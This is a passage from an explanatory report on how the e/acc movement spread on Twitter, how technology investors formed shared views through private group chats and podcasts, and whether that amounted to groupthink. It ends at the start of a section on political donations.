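Other claims could not become law at all. A court could not determine whether a company had obeyed the will of the universe, or whether a regulation had reduced the variance of civilisation too much. The beliefs that markets are a form of intelligence, that growth is the source of everything good and that machines would be worthy heirs to humanity may influence how legislators vote, but they could not themselves be laws. The claim that slowing AI is a form of murder could not be prosecuted in practice, because a prosecutor would have to name a victim and prove that an AI nobody built would have saved them.

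## How e/acc spread on Twitter from 2022 to 2024

People joined e/acc by adding "e/acc" to their names on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. They did not have to read the founders' arguments about entropy, so the label could spread much further than those arguments.

### From late-night talk to a newsletter

The movement grew out of Twitter Spaces, which are live audio conversations that users can listen to or join. Verdon began using them in about 2021, when he was working on secret projects at Google X, a research laboratory, and felt isolated. He described this in a February 2024 Space, transcribed in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024). In the diyhpl.us transcript, bayeslord remembers five or ten people, sometimes twenty, talking at three or four in the morning. They made fun of effective altruists, and over a month or two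 they worked out beliefs that they felt many people already held but had no name for.

The name "e/acc" followed an existing pattern. Accelerationists on Twitter had already been sorting themselves into "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"), according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. The group behind e/acc had four members: @zestular, who also wrote as Swarthy, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. Jezos thinks @zestular came up with the name. Swarthy published a newsletter defining the term on 31 May 2022, and by the next day some of the group were on Twitter taking credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". Jezos later remembered the first post as being on his own newsletter, which he can no longer open, but in his *Notes* of July 2022 he referred readers to Swarthy's.

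At first, most people who responded to e/acc were puzzled. The New Atlantis reports that several users asked what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers".

Growth was slow for the rest of the year. Know Your Meme highlighted a June 2022 joke about an e/acc flag, which had just over 200 likes ten months later, and two October posts that did about as well. Jezos lost his original account after he tweeted that COVID came from a laboratory. Twitter told him to log in and delete the tweet, but he could not log in because he had registered with a disposable email address, so he started a new account. By early 2023, @zestular had stopped posting.

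### Investors and reporters arrive in 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the pause letter followed in March 2023. The founders now had a large audience for arguments about AI, and a well-known proposal to attack.

The founders also had Andreessen's support. When he joined a Twitter Space with Jezos and bayeslord in early 2023, he said he was not sure that he was "a full effective accelerationist". He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist", said the world had suffered from too little growth since the 1970s, and asked whether that counted. "Nailed it," Jezos replied. Andreessen already held this view and found that the label fitted it, which is some evidence that the founders did not convert him.

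The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose writes in *The Automation Race* that he first came across e/acc in late 2022 and thought it a fringe novelty, the work of bored technology workers who talked late into the night. His opinion changed a few months later, when he saw people like Andreessen joining the movement's Twitter Spaces. Some who came were critical. The musician Grimes told the founders in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out", and that frightened people at non-profits would push for regulation.

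The press was covering e/acc by the summer of 2023. On 28 July Business Insider described it as an obscure theory that Silicon Valley had taken to, and in early September The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023) noted that the tag had begun "popping up in user profiles", including those of Andreessen and Tan. The technology newsletter Ben's Bites also says the two investors joined that summer. Andreessen published his manifesto in October.

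On 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco, hundreds of people went to a party called "Keep AI Open" at a nearby nightclub. A banner read "Accelerate or Die". Grimes was the DJ, though she said she deeply disagreed with the movement and had come to play in "enemy territory". Verdon's start-up, Extropic, was a sponsor.

### The OpenAI board crisis

Eleven days later, on Friday 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and many e/acc supporters concluded that the firing was an attempt by people who feared AI to stop the leading AI company.

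In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, an article for The Independent, Io Dodds collected reactions to OpenAI's firing of Altman. Within eight hours, the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis had described it as the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Verdon predicted that no one would trust doomers again. Andreessen tweeted "E/acc!", and Lichtenberg (2023), writing in Fortune that weekend, read his posts as an "I told you so". Altman returned to his job within five days, after most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave.

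The supporters may well have misread what happened. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that fear of human extinction played little part in the decision. The directors were mainly worried that Altman was gathering power and making himself impossible to supervise, and some employees had accused him of dishonesty.

The misreading still helped e/acc. Reporters had to explain a confusing fight at a famous company, and "doomers against accelerationists" gave them a story with two named sides. Molly White wrote in Citation Needed that the phrase began to enter the mainstream with the rift at OpenAI. It is hard to say how much the crisis added, because the movement was already growing. The party had already taken place, and the technology news site The Information had run a long article on e/acc in October. Two weeks after the crisis, Forbes gave reporters another reason to write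 about the movement.

### Forbes names Verdon

Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos in an article on 1 December 2023. Media forensics specialists at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Verdon and Jezos and found that the voices matched. Verdon says the reporters also went through company filings and his private Facebook account, and contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He then confirmed that he was Jezos.

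The magazine said his identity was a matter of public interest. Verdon disagreed, and in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* he asked why someone should lose their anonymity for reaching 50,000 followers. He argued that executives at AI companies had cared what his community thought of them, and that they would now know where to apply pressure. But readers had a reason to want to know that Verdon was running a company that develops AI hardware while his alter ego campaigned against restrictions on AI.

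Forbes's unmasking of Verdon as Jezos did no visible harm to the movement. Roose thought it had removed some of the mystique without dampening anyone's enthusiasm, and Jezos gained followers. On 29 December, Lex Fridman introduced Verdon as the creator of e/acc on his popular interview podcast, soon after an episode with Jeff Bezos. Verdon said that by February strangers were recognising him in the streets of San Francisco.

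At a defence conference in early December, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned against bringing the "move fast and break things" attitude of "effective acceleration" to AI. Roose wrote that e/acc supporters took such warnings as a sign that they had "trolled the right people".

### Why the label was easy to pass on

Twitter users who added "e/acc" to their display names advertised it with every later post, whatever the subject. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the design lecturer Ruby Justice Thelot, who compares such labels to naming one's university in a profile, because they let people associate themselves with something they are proud of. One Twitter user less kindly called them "pronouns for tech people".

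Joking made the label safer to adopt, because anyone criticized for it could say they hadn't meant it. Having an enemy, the doomers, made it more attractive. Thelot thinks labels like this one appeal to technology workers because they give them a common opponent and a sense that "we're doing something really good." Insults also do well on social media. Verdon told Forbes that he was a gentle Canadian in person and that the algorithms amplified the intensity of Beff Jezos.

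Pseudonyms helped e/acc spread at first. Engineers at large companies could mock their employers' caution without being identified. Verdon said he had not realised how much his real name restricted his thinking until he wrote without it. He also liked that readers would judge his arguments without knowing his qualifications.

Above all, e/acc had no organization to join. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who went looking for allies, told Dodds that he could find no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network of people using the name. Nobody could turn people away or expel them, so people with quite different views could belong. The investor Nick Davidov told Dodds that e/acc was about solving present problems with more progress, while the engineer Rohan Pandey saw in it "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". By late 2023,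 e/acc had at least seven sub-labels, and supporters in an informal Twitter poll split about evenly between left and right.

The founders disagree about how much of e/acc's spread they planned. Jezos says he designed it as a weapon of "memetic warfare" to spread optimism. Bayeslord remembers its spread as more accidental. He says the founders were too busy to write long rebuttals of their critics, so they published short notes, and the doctrine's vagueness gave opponents less to attack. He says they were surprised by how fast it spread.

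### How one adopter can bring in hundreds

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model that is useful for thinking about such fashions. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must do something before that person will do it too. Suppose that in a crowd of a hundred, one person will riot alone, another will riot if one person already has, the next needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. All hundred end up rioting. If the person who needs one is replaced by somebody who needs two, the crowd is almost identical, but only the first person riots.

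Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that news and diseases can spread through a social network by single contacts, but that people usually need encouragement from several contacts before they adopt behaviour that is risky, demanding or embarrassing. They called this complex contagion. An acquaintance in a distant circle can pass on a rumour but will seldom start a fashion there. People could hear about e/acc from one tweet, but putting it next to their own names, where employers and investors would see it, was the kind of step people prefer not to take alone.

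In an invented example, ten people in a technology scene of 1,000 start using the label, and each of the others will add it once they see it on enough of the accounts they follow. Then a famous investor whom all the others follow adds it because he likes the joke.

| Group | Labels each must see | Labels seen before the investor joins | Labels seen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 friends of the originators | 2 | 2, so they join | 3 |
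| 100 engineers | 3 | 2, so they stay out | 3, so they join |
| 400 start-up employees | 5 | 0 | 5 (the investor and four engineers), so they join |
| 469 other people | 20 | 0 | 10, so they stay out |

The trend stalls at 30 people until the investor joins, then grows to 531. He raises the number of labels each engineer sees from two to three, without giving anyone a new argument. If his only followers had been five of the engineers, the total would have been 36. The first 30 people were also necessary. Without them, each engineer would have seen one label instead of three, and the investor would have been the only user.

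In this example, the originators and the investor were both necessary, so asking which of them was responsible would make little sense. The same may be true of the e/acc founders and Andreessen, who had a far larger following than they did.

But people who follow one another could all have added the e/acc label in the summer of 2023 without influencing each other. Bayeslord says e/acc spread because many people already agreed with it and only lacked a word for it. ChatGPT also made a great many people think about AI at the same time. Telling these explanations apart would require a dated record of who added the label and whom they followed at the time.

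### The founders and investors who took it up

An early 2024 article in The New Atlantis names five technology figures who had taken notice of e/acc. It reports that "some of" them had added the label to their names or biographies, but doesn't identify those who had.

| Person | Position at the time | Evidence of attachment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Label in his profile, praise for the founders in his manifesto | Profile by September 2023, manifesto in October |
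| Garry Tan | President of Y Combinator | Label in his profile | By September 2023 |
| Chris Prucha | Co-founder of the software company Notion | Named by The New Atlantis | Early 2024 |
| Ciaran Lee | Co-founder of the software company Intercom | Named by The New Atlantis | Early 2024 |
| Jim O'Neill | Science investor and former official | Named by The New Atlantis | Early 2024 |

There is therefore good evidence that two of the people put the e/acc label in their profiles. For the other three, the evidence shows interest in e/acc and perhaps more. O'Neill matters to this report because he became deputy secretary of health in 2025.

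Dodds adds three more supporters from business: Davidov, Lewis and Martin Shkreli, who had been to prison for fraud before he started a medical AI company. That makes eight named founders and investors, not counting Verdon. Altman does not belong on the list, because he was joking when he replied to Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me", and he spent much of 2023 warning politicians that AI might be dangerous.

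Eight is a small number for a movement that reporters described as sweeping Silicon Valley. There were certainly more, because Pandey's gathering included well-known founders and investors whom Dodds does not name. But nobody has shown that even a large minority of investors ever used the label.

### How large was the movement?

The available counts come from journalists, a website about memes and the founders' own recollections.

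| What somebody counted | Number | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the early Spaces | 5 to 20 | About 2022 | diyhpl.us |
| Likes on the flag joke | Over 200 in ten months | From June 2022 | Know Your Meme |
| Guests at "Keep AI Open" | Hundreds | November 2023 | Roose |
| Followers of Beff Jezos, as Verdon recalled | 50,000 | Just before Forbes named him | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Followers of Beff Jezos | 67,100 | Just after Forbes named him | Santiago Cortés |
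| Guests at Pandey's gathering | About 65 | By early 2024 | Dodds |

If both follower counts are right, Jezos's following grew by about a third around the time Forbes revealed his identity. But not all of his followers supported e/acc. They included reporters, AI safety researchers and people who enjoyed the jokes, and some accounts were probably automated. Party attendance is also weak evidence of support, since guests may have come to see Grimes. The e/acc shop, which sold hoodies and notebooks, is even weaker evidence. A commenter on *Effective X* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that anyone could set up such a shop in a few hours with ChatGPT.

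One opponent of e/acc, writing in the effective altruism forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, believed that a "smallish group" of e/acc users strongly influenced Twitter arguments about whether AI could cause extinction. That is plausible, because a few people who post constantly can dominate a discussion, but it is one participant's view.

No published study seems to have mapped the e/acc and AI safety communities on Twitter and measured the links between them. The nearest work has other aims:

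- Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, traced replies, retweets and mentions in the argument over the pause letter. They compared the mood and vocabulary of tweets before and after it, but did not sort users into camps.
- *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the effective altruism forum, started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts and expanded outwards through the people they followed. Its author left out everyone with more than 300,000 followers, which removes Andreessen, and chose the first accounts for quality, which may have left out e/acc from the beginning.
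- *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) comes closest in method. Its authors collected the follow links within seventeen communities on Bluesky, a rival to X, including 349 pro-AI activists and 588 anti-AI ones. Interest in AI there came in short, sharp bursts and not as steady growth. But these are different people on a different network, years later, and being pro-AI is not the same as being e/acc.

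Researchers could measure the use of the e/acc suffix well. Programmers have done something similar for ".eth", a suffix that cryptocurrency enthusiasts put in their Twitter names. Ecosyste.ms' *ETH Leaderboard* describes software that ranked those accounts by followers and recorded when each one entered the list. A researcher studying e/acc would need old copies of profiles from several dates between 2022 and 2026, and a fixed group, such as every founder whom Y Combinator funded in a given period. Counting only accounts that use the label would give their number, but not their share of the industry.

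If 3% of founders used the suffix, a random sample of only 1,000 would estimate that share to within about one percentage point. Testing whether people copied one another would be harder, since the researcher would also need to know who followed whom on each date. Cost is another obstacle, because Twitter has abolished the free academic access that Jess and Bayhan used to collect tweets.

### What became of the label after 2024

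The label still seemed to be gaining popularity in January 2024, when Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) told readers to expect to hear "a whole lot more" about it. After Trump won the election that November, several technology executives looked forward to lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism when commenting on the result. Critics also kept using the name. The following May, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) attacked effective accelerationism as an active movement led by Verdon.

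Others thought e/acc was over or had hardly existed. *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked whether there were many e/accs. The writer had spoken to about three, and each had unusual views that the others did not share. "E/acc was a brief meme, which died," one commenter answered. Another thought it was real but existed mostly on the internet. These are the opinions of opponents who had little contact with the movement, not measurements of its size.

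Use of the suffix may have fallen, but without profile counts, both the fall and the reasons for it are guesses. A label is most useful to people who feel outnumbered, and by 2025 investors who wanted AI free of regulation had the White House on their side. Some users may also have removed the suffix because they were tired of the joke or did not want to look like Trump supporters.

The forum writer also thought e/acc still seemed important because journalists who interview AI safety researchers want somebody colourful to argue the opposite case. The typical opponent, perhaps an AI company employee who finds the subject tiresome and has never thought much about it, makes a dull interview. *The AI Doc*, a documentary the writer had just watched, gave a good deal of time to AI optimists, and perhaps the most to Beff Jezos.

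## Private chats, podcasts and agreement among investors

Many technology investors talked every day in private groups on the encrypted messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal, where they could find people who agreed with them without putting a label in a Twitter profile. These groups took off about two years before e/acc began. The fullest account is Semafor's *The group chats that changed America* (2025), for which the journalist Ben Smith spoke to about 20 participants. Smith concluded that the chats did more than anything else to create the "tech right", the technology investors and founders who allied themselves with Trump's Republican Party around 2024. But he mentions AI only in passing and doesn't mention e/acc, so his article is better evidence of how these investors formed their politics than of how they formed their views on AI.

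### How the chats began

A few chat groups existed by 2019, but most started after COVID-19 arrived. In April 2020 Andreessen published "It's Time to Build", an essay calling for a revival of American industry. He and Sriram Krishnan, then a consultant, wanted to recreate the free-flowing conversation of the early Hacker News, a forum for programmers. They decided against Telegram because of its security and Russian ties. That spring Krishnan started a WhatsApp group called "Build" with a dozen leading figures from Silicon Valley. Within a year he had launched dozens more, on subjects from design to AI. He joined Andreessen's firm, a16z, in 2021, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a series of critical profiles.

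Erik Torenberg, an entrepreneur, independently set up his own groups. The technology groups were mostly on WhatsApp and the political ones mostly on Signal. Andreessen joined many of both men's groups and was often the most active member. One participant guessed that Andreessen spent half his life on a hundred groups at once.

Krishnan explained his methods in *Group chats rule the world* (2024). He wrote that a good group needs talkative people with new ideas, and a host who calms them down when they start to dominate. The host should also remove anyone who breaks confidentiality or has contributed nothing for a while. Krishnan thought that groups of more than 100 people seldom lasted. He thanked Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, for reading drafts, so his circle included at least one person who disagreed with Andreessen about AI.

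### The turn to the right

Two participants told Semafor that the early chats rarely mentioned Trump. Executives complained about employees who wanted them to declare support for causes such as Black Lives Matter, and discussed how to defeat Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney.

In July 2020 a group of mostly liberal intellectuals published a letter in Harper's Magazine defending open debate. Some of them joined a Signal group called "Everything Is Fine", along with Andreessen and the conservative activist Christopher Rufo. Two members, Thomas Chatterton Williams and Kmele Foster, co-wrote a newspaper article opposing laws that restricted how schools taught about race, and the conservatives felt betrayed. By one participant's account, Andreessen attacked Williams personally. The group broke up after a year. Rufo told Smith that he saw the chats as a good investment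 of his time "to radicalize tech elites".

In May 2022 Andreessen asked Richard Hanania, a conservative academic, to "make me a chat of smart right-wing people". Hanania gathered eight or ten, including Torenberg and Katherine Boyle of a16z. Andreessen was therefore looking for conservatives to talk to well before he spoke publicly with the founders of e/acc in early 2023. The first e/acc newsletter also came out in May 2022, but nothing connects it to the chat.

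Torenberg created the largest of the known groups, "Chatham House", in the summer of 2024. He named it after the British institute whose rule allows people to repeat what they hear at a meeting but not to say who said it. Its roughly 300 members included the economist Larry Summers, the Democratic billionaire Mark Cuban and the conservative broadcaster Ben Shapiro. Torenberg said he wanted the left and right to have real conversations. Two conservative members saw it as a way to win over centrists who were curious about Trump.

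In May 2025 Andreessen sent angry messages about universities to another group chat, on WhatsApp, that included White House officials. Tiku (2025) reported this in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen says colleges will ‘pay the price’ for DEI*, a Washington Post story based on screenshots and interviews with two members. Officials used the group to discuss AI policy with technology leaders and academics, according to *Billionaire Trump ally Marc Andreessen warns elite universities will ‘pay the price’*, a summary of the Post's story. Andreessen called Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology political lobbying operations and wanted the National Science Foundation, which funds research, to receive "the bureaucratic death penalty". Hetzner (2025), in *Leaked message show Marc Andreessen blasting elite colleges over DEI*, noted that the foundation had helped pay for the work behind his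 first fortune, the Netscape web browser.

The leak showed that investors and officials had a private place to talk about AI, but the published messages do not include what they said about it.

### Why members wanted privacy

Members describe the chats as a refuge from conformity. Torenberg told Semafor that many people in 2020 thought social media tolerated only one set of opinions, and that private groups let them disagree and feel less alone. In an interview that Shortform's *#458* (2025) dates to January 2025, Andreessen compared the chats to samizdat, the writings that Soviet dissidents secretly copied and shared. He also discussed "preference falsification", economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly saying what one does not privately believe. When enough people do this, each overestimates how many others sincerely hold the official view.

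This account is partly believable. Executives faced pressure from employees and the public in 2020, and people speak more freely when they do not expect the press to quote them. The comparison with Soviet dissidents is weaker, because some of the people in these chats were billionaires and Andreessen could reach more than a million Twitter followers whenever he liked.

By 2025, Musk owned X, and one chat member told Smith that people were now afraid to criticise Trump there. The chats' privacy, which had protected conservatives from progressive opinion, could now protect Trump's critics from conservatives.

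### The public side of the network

The investors and entrepreneurs David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg host "All-In", the best known of the investors' podcasts, which they began in 2020. Basu (2026) writes in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the podcast's network of investors now supplies the White House with people, above all Sacks, and with ideas. A White House spokesman replied that Trump listens to many kinds of experts and that his openness to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead.

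Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and a member of the private group Chatham House, hosts the podcast "American Optimist", where he interviewed Guillaume Verdon. In his introduction to the episode, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale calls e/acc an important movement and "the antidote" to gloom about technology. This endorsement is the clearest link between the private groups and e/acc.

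Torenberg built a podcast network called Turpentine, which a16z bought in April 2025 when it made him a partner. In *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (2025), Andreessen wrote that the two had spoken nearly every day since 2019 and credited him with a role in the national "vibe shift", a turn away from progressive culture. Torenberg had planned to combine investing, media and networks in his own business. He says in *Joining a16z* that Andreessen told him to "do it all here, but bigger". Not every Turpentine programme follows the firm's opinions; for example, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, takes the dangers of AI seriously. He has also interviewed a16z's head of AI policy at length.

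a16z has sometimes called itself a media company that makes its money by investing. By 2026, according to a16z's *What is New Media in 2026*, it had a million followers on X, a quarter of a million newsletter subscribers and a million podcast downloads a month. In *What is New Media?* (2025), Torenberg, Alex Danco and colleagues offer the companies a16z invests in a service to "win the internet for a day", with videos, essays, interviews and tweets all timed for a product launch. They also say that the firm starts group chats and holds dinners, so that talented people will meet one another and its companies. Most of this work sells products and recruits staff. But the same channels can carry political arguments, as the reissued podcast episode about Andreessen's manifesto did.

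In April 2026 a16z funded "Monitoring the Situation", a round-the-clock livestream on X in which prominent users react to the news. Rival AI interests were buying media too. Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026) reported that OpenAI had bought TBPN, a popular technology talk show, for a sum said to be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The show now reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's political strategist.

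People in this network also meet politicians in person. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser, and the investors Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov founded the Hill and Valley Forum in 2023. It began as a private dinner and became an annual conference in Washington, where lawmakers meet founders and investors who want America to out-compete China. In July 2025 the forum and "All-In" hosted the event at which Trump presented his AI plan.

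### From chat to podcast to press

Krishnan compares a group chat to the small club where a comedian tries out jokes before a television special. A member makes an argument, and the others mock it, improve it or add examples. Those who like the result repeat it in their own words on X or a podcast. A reporter may then hear the same opinion from several well-known people and assume that each reached it alone. Williams, who saw this inside one of Andreessen's groups, told Semafor that it happens on the left too.

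Hidden contact matters because agreement is much better evidence when people reach it independently than when they copy each other. Suppose five investors each judge yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. If all five reach the same answer independently, it is about 88% likely to be right, but if four of them copied the fifth, it is only 60% likely to be right.

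Repetition can also make an idea seem true. In what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade, people hear a claim often, find it more plausible because it comes easily to mind, and repeat it to others. *Antimemetics*, a blog post by mc about Nadia Asparouhova's book of the same name, describes private chats as places where people rehearse ideas and then arrange to support them in public. The post notes that Andreessen has written about availability cascades.

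Some steps on this route are on record. A podcast debate between Cuban and the Republican entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy started as an argument in a chat. For AI, only the later steps are visible:

1. In August 2026 "All-In" discussed whether AI companies were using fear to capture their regulators, an argument Andreessen had made in his June 2023 essay.
2. In September, after a former Anthropic researcher's warnings attracted attention in Washington, the hosts spent much of an episode presenting the alarm as an organised "doomer" campaign, according to Basu.
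3. The same month Sacks told a national television audience, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Andreessen had called it a moral panic three years earlier. The word is too common to prove that Sacks took it from him, and neither man tests it in any published chat message.

Investors can also take their arguments directly to policymakers without first making them popular. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly call a16z before anyone else outside government when they consider measures affecting AI companies. They speak to Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist in Washington.

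### Why investors tend to agree

Investors had money at stake. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) reports that a16z manages $90 billion and has large holdings in AI and cryptocurrency. Revolving Door Project notes that the firm had also invested in LendUp, an online lender whose lending business the federal consumer finance agency shut down in 2021. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk isn’t the only tech leader* reports that investors who had long ignored Washington took an interest once the Biden administration increased its oversight of cryptocurrency and AI.

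Venture capital's business model adds to the incentive. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a stake that has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. On average, the fund gains $90 million. Now suppose the company's product also has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage to strangers, an average loss of $500 million. If the company cannot pay for the damage, the fund loses no more than its $10 million. A rule against the product would cost the fund $90 million on average and save the strangers more than five times as much. Andreessen would answer that this leaves out the customers, who in his view receive nearly all the benefit of an innovation. If their gains were large enough, the rule would be a mistake, but the fund would oppose it whether or not it was one.

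Investors with different holdings sometimes disagree. In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, compared releasing advanced AI openly to publishing the secrets of the Manhattan Project. Andreessen, whose firm had invested in the open-source developer Mistral, attacked the analogy on X. Both men may have been sincere, but their positions also suited their investments.

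Investors also have to consider their reputation among founders. The founders of promising companies can often choose their investors, so a16z pitches itself to them, sometimes over a dinner with Andreessen that lasts until two in the morning. An investor who calls for tighter rules may put off founders he wants to back.

Most founders probably dislike regulation. In a study published in 2019, the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were liberal on taxes, social questions and trade but conservative on regulation, an unusual combination among rich Americans. The survey was done years before the first e/acc post and before most of the chats, so investors who praised light regulation were telling founders something many already believed.

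The last reason is that the same people keep working together. Andreessen and Torenberg co-invested in at least ten companies, including Figma and Flexport. Yael Hochberg, Alexander Ljungqvist and Yang Lu found in 2007 that better-connected American venture firms earned better returns, which gives each firm a reason to stay on good terms with the others. But Paul Gompers, Vladimir Mukharlyamov and Yuhai Xuan found in 2016 that venture capitalists preferred to invest with people who shared their ethnic background, school or former employer, and that investments made on this basis were less likely to succeed. They attributed this to worse decisions after investing.

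These studies show that investors have reasons to stay close to one another and that closeness can impair their judgement even when their own money is at risk, but none measured opinions on AI policy. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed how fast people in such a network can act. Read, a technology columnist, writes that a WhatsApp group of more than 200 founders seems to have been instrumental in the run on the bank. Depositors could join the run without suppressing any doubts, because a depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has good reason to do the same.

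Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that the investors' real purpose was always access to power, since Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz stayed loyal to Trump after he acted against AI companies. Their loyalty is weak evidence of their original motives, because investors who had backed Trump for his AI policy would also want to keep their access to him when that policy changed.

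### Was it groupthink?

In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis defined groupthink as what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. His main examples were government blunders, such as the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He later listed the conditions that make groupthink likely.

| Janis's condition | Evidence from the chats | Met? |
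|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group whose members value belonging | Many members were fond of the chats and compared them to literary salons. Chatham House, with about 300 people, was looser. | Mostly, in small groups |
| Isolation from outside opinion | Outsiders could not read the messages, but members followed the news and argued with critics on X. | Partly |
| A leader who promotes his own view | Andreessen asked for a right-wing group, and one participant saw writers bend to the tastes of billionaires. Torenberg wanted both sides. | In some groups |
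| No methodical way to weigh alternatives | Krishnan's advice to hosts is about keeping conversation lively, not testing claims. | Yes |
| Similar backgrounds and beliefs | Technology executives filled the early groups. Chatham House included prominent Democrats. | Less so over time |
| Stress from an outside threat, with little hope of a better plan than the leader's | Members feared public attacks and, later, Biden's regulators. They had no deadline and no single plan. | Partly |
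| Recent failures or moral dilemmas that lower members' confidence | The leading members were rich and successful. | No good evidence |

Hanania's group fits the list better than Chatham House does. He told Semafor that the group had become a "vehicle for groupthink". When he objected to Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, he sensed that the others did not want to hear his objections, because defeating the left mattered more to them. He left in June 2023. He is not a neutral witness, since he had fallen out with the group, and a friend of Andreessen's said Hanania was the one whose politics had changed.

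Some members of Chatham House were also intolerant of dissent. In April 2025 Sacks, by then AI czar, called the group worthless because, he said, its loudest members suffered from "Trump Derangement Syndrome", an insult for people who dislike the president. He asked Torenberg to create a new one with "just smart people". The broadcaster Tucker Carlson, the investor Shaun Maguire and the cryptocurrency billionaire Tyler Winklevoss left the group. Lehmann (2025), in *The Group Chat From Hell Has Been Exposed*, argues that such episodes prove the members wanted only debate that confirmed their prejudices.

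But Sacks was complaining because he saw people loudly disagreeing with Trump. That same month Lonsdale told Balaji Srinivasan, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, in front of all of Chatham House that his view of China was "insane CCP [Chinese Communist Party] thinking". Srinivasan replied that China had performed extremely well for 45 years. He also became a leading critic of Trump's tariffs, which Rufo said had caused "a big split on the tech right". On "All-In", Calacanis often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation. These arguments show that groupthink did not extend to every subject.

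None of the known quarrels was about whether to regulate AI, and Calacanis broadly agrees with his co-hosts that the technology is revolutionary. People with the same investments and the same dislike of regulation would agree without any pressure, so this agreement does not show that anyone suppressed doubts about AI. Showing groupthink on AI would require finding members who privately favoured stricter rules but kept quiet, and none has come forward.

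Two simpler processes could explain much of the network's drift. One is group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme as they talk. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, French students who already admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after discussing him. Hanania's remark that Andreessen "radicalized over time" fits this pattern. The other is that less extreme members leave. If ten people rate their opposition to AI rules from 1 to 10 and each picks a different number, the average is 5.5. If the three least opposed leave, the average rises to 7 although nobody has changed their mind.

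Read prefers a third explanation, which he borrows from Marxism. He thinks the chats turned rich people with similar lives and no common politics into a class with a shared programme. In his account, members of a class can argue about tariffs and still unite against a common opponent. Lonsdale wrote on X that he and Srinivasan would "always be on the same side against communists and lefty journalists."

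### What the disappearing messages leave unknown

Signal can delete messages after as little as 30 seconds. Andreessen said people switched to a five-minute limit before sending something especially inflammatory, so the most revealing messages are the most likely to be missing. He also deleted many of his messages in the group that officials used for AI policy. Hanania's chat survives only as a list of the joke names Andreessen gave it, such as "Biden 2024 Reelect Committee". Most members who spoke to Smith had no screenshots or would not share them.

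Outsiders therefore cannot establish who first raised AI regulation in the groups, whether anyone defended it, or whether the founders' posts about e/acc came up. It is also unclear how much members planned what they would say in public. The political journalist Mark Halperin told Semafor that Trump supporters in the chats exchanged tactics and "ad hoc assignments", which could mean anything from an organised campaign to asking a friend to share an article.

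The gap may be smaller for the period after Trump took office. Federal law requires officials who discuss government business on a private messaging account to copy the messages to an official one within 20 days. If the officials in the AI policy group obeyed this law, some of what investors told them in 2025 should still be in government files.

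## Political money from the 2024 election to the 2026 midterms

Donations to federal campaigns leave a public record because political committees must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Journalists have built trackers from those reports. The filings are a good guide to who paid and which candidates benefited, but not to why the donors gave or what they got in return.

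### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

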